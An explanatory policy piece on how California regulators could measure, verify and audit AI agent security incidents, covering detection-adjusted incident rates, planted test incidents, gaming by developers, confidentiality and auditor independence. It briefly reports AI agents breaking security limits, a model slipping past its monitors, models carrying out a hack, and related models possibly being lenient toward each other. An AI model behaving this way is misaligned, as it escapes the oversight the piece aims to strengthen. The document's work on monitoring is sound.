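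Suppose two developers report how often their AI agents break security limits. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 3 |
| Agent-hours | 4,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Reported incidents per million agent-hours | 3 | 15 |
| Share of incidents the developer detects | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated incidents per million agent-hours | 3.75 | 75 |
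| Estimated incidents in total | 15 | 15 |
| Estimated incidents missed | 3 | 12 |

The estimated rate comes from this formula:

*Estimated rate* = reported incidents ÷ (agent-hours × share detected)

A regulator who saw only the counts would conclude that A had four times as many incidents as B and would probably investigate A first. Dividing by exposure makes B's reported rate five times A's, and correcting for detection makes it 20 times A's. Each developer had about 15 incidents, but B ran its agents for far fewer hours and missed 12 of its incidents.

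B had only three incidents, but they aren't easy to dismiss as bad luck. If both developers had the same underlying rate of reported incidents, B would have three or more of the 15 only about 3% of the time.

The share of incidents detected is the hardest figure to obtain. If B planted 50 incidents and its monitors caught 10, its true detection rate would probably lie between 11% and 33%, and its estimated incident rate between about 45 and 135 per million agent-hours. This range is wide, but even its lower end is far above A's rate. A larger concern is that real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case the estimated incident rate would be too low.

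Agent-hours are also an imperfect measure of exposure. An hour in a sealed test environment is less risky than an hour with access to a company's email, so developers should report the two separately.

### Keeping the figures usable

The Commission could question X about its moderators because it had a figure from six months earlier to compare against. Regulators lose this kind of comparison when a developer replaces a test. If a model scores 30% on the old version and its successor scores 45% on a new one, nobody can tell whether the successor is more capable or the new test is easier. The developer could find out by running both versions on one of the models.

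A regulator also needs to be able to drop a bad metric, which can conflict with keeping a series comparable. The EU added precision and recall to platforms' reports through a regulation under the Digital Services Act, without amending the act itself. California's legislators wrote the definition of a critical safety incident into SB 53, so changing it would take a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, had advised the state to make thresholds adaptable and to allow for "revising or replacing metrics if needed." A sensible compromise would be to let the regulator change the required figures at short notice but make developers report the old and new versions together for a year.

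Regulators should also be able to check one record against another, as the EU's database lets them do for platforms. AI developers could file each incident individually as well as publishing totals. Records kept by others would be a better check, because a company can make two of its own records agree. Organisations that an AI agent has attacked could report to the same state office as the developer, and bills for computing power could help verify the number of agent-hours.

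The office should be able to ask developers about any discrepancies and about what they measure internally, and developers should have to answer by a deadline.

False or missing reports should carry a separate penalty, as in the British and Australian cases. But a fine deters companies only if they expect to be caught. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a large developer that hides an incident with a 5% chance of being caught faces an expected fine of at most $50,000. California could raise the fine, but increasing the chance of discovery would also help the state learn about the incidents.

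### Where the comparison with platforms fails

Platforms make millions of moderation decisions a day, so their error rates can be measured fairly precisely. Serious AI incidents are rare, and one could do more damage than thousands of minor ones. If a developer's agents work for 4 million hours without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per million hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the agents work 100 million hours a year, that rate would mean 75 serious incidents a year. Rates are therefore most useful for small failures and near misses. A regulator needs a full account of each serious incident, much as it would after a plane crash.

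AI models also change much faster than platforms' moderation teams. If a developer released four models in six months, an average over that period would mix systems with very different abilities. Developers should break figures down by model and file a new report when a model's access to outside systems or its abilities change materially, even if the next regular report isn't due.

Some details are also dangerous to publish. A platform can reveal how many scam posts it missed without teaching anyone to write a scam, but an account of how a model got past its monitors could help other people get past them too. The best test for publishing a detail is whether outsiders need it to judge the developer's conduct or would mainly use it to cause harm.

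| Subject | Public | For the regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rates | Totals, agent-hours and detection rates, by model and severity | Logs and the planted incidents |
| Serious incidents | What happened and how many organisations it affected, once the developer has fixed the flaw | A full account within days, including flaws still open |
| Dangerous abilities | The developer's rating and its main reasons | Test questions, successful attacks and biological details |
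| Unreleased models | Whether the developer's own rules require extra safeguards | What the models can do and how staff use them |
| Outside testing | Who tested, for how long, with what access, and whether they agreed with the developer | The testers' full report |

Officials can also misuse secrecy or forget to end it, so confidential material should have a date on which the regulator must publish it or explain the delay. California's yearly summary of incidents must omit anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. The trade secrets exception is the easiest to overuse, because a company could claim it for almost any unflattering detail about its systems.

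The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a proposal from Anthropic for checking the redactions in developers' risk reports. Independent evaluators would read the full report and publish a review that covers, among other things, whether the redactions were justified. This is a good idea because readers could learn that a redaction was unjustified without seeing the redacted text.

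### Cost, gaming and candour

Bommasani and colleagues note that platforms spend a lot on collecting and maintaining their figures, and that some people wonder whether the money would do more good elsewhere. This is a fair objection to long lists of figures, but a weaker one to a short list that a developer needs anyway. A company that doesn't know how many incidents its monitors miss can't know whether its agents are safe. Bad reporting also takes up recipients' time, as Amazon's reports did.

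Developers could also game the figures. If B ran idle agents for another 3.8 million hours, its reported rate would fall from 15 to 0.75 per million even though its working agents behaved no differently. B could also plant incidents that its monitors were sure to catch. The regulator should therefore count only hours in which agents carry out tasks, and should have outside testers choose the planted incidents and keep them secret. Developers will find other tricks, which is another reason to let the regulator revise the metrics.

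The objection that reporting discourages candour is harder to answer. If B improved its monitoring until it caught 80% of incidents, it would report 12 instead of three, and a newspaper could truthfully write that its reported incidents had quadrupled. Publishing the detection rate would protect B somewhat, since readers could see that the estimated total was still 15. Regulators could also waive the fine for an error that a developer finds and corrects promptly, and impose a much higher one if somebody else finds it first. Neither measure would protect a developer from being sued over the incident itself.

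### Free-speech limits in the United States

American courts may not allow every reporting duty, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the Attorney General on their moderation policies. A lower court refused to suspend the reporting duties, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024).

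The court objected that companies would have to reveal whether and how they defined contested categories such as hate speech. According to Daily Journal's *California's business reporting law for social media companies raises First Amendment issues*, the court saw this as forcing companies to share opinions, which goes further than stating the terms of a sale. AEI reported that in February 2025 the two sides agreed to a permanent ban on enforcing key parts of the law, while less problematic parts stayed in force.

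In a later case, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits," according to Lawfare, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit. Much depends on which standard the courts apply. LawAI notes that courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that regulate speech by its content. Laws rarely survive that test, because the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts are more lenient when a law requires businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell.

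California would therefore be safer asking for facts than for opinions. The number of hours an agent ran, the date an incident began and the result of a named test are facts, though a company might dispute their relevance. A requirement to rate loss of control is more open to legal challenge because the rating is the developer's own judgement. Unlike a definition of hate speech, the rating addresses a technical question about the developer's product, but a court might not find that difference decisive.

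Confidential reports may also be easier to defend in court. AB 587's reports were meant for publication, whereas SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. If courts struck down some written disclosures, the state could still try to require access to the models for testing, which regulates a company's conduct more than its speech.

### Who checks the reports

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling an audit of whether an AI system has the controls that state law requires must first register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct,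 and the state can remove it from the registry.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813's framework voluntary, and the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says that no developer needs an audit to operate in California. A careful developer may still want one because a court can consider it if the developer's model harms someone, but a careless developer has less reason to pay for an audit that might go badly.

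SB 813 also doesn't ensure that the state learns what the verifiers find. They must report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding or governance, but not on the models they assessed. A version legislators considered in June would have had a new state commission write standards for AI systems. Under the final law, each prospective verifier proposes its own tests and metrics. That is better than letting the audited companies set the criteria, as they often did in the EU's first platform audits, but two verifiers could still give the same model very different results.

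The rules on independence are mixed. Under SB 813, a developer can pay for its own assessment at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could start work at the company the week after the audit ends. The bill also bars auditors from taking on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, which may cover some of these cases.

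The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face hack shows how dependent a checker can be on the company it is checking. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR analysed the incident with a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack. The choice of model is a bigger concern than the free access, because related models may miss the same things or be lenient towards each other. A regulator could require a second analysis with another company's model.

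The amount is small for a large developer, at 0.08% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. The state would also have costs, which it estimated at $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Fees on auditors would cover part of the registry's funding under the law.

Newsom has since told state agencies to speed up work on both laws. The recommendations his administration released in November go further. He says they would have the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing. These measures would close the largest gap in the two laws, but legislators haven't passed them yet, and at the current pace OpenAI alone could release several more models before they do.
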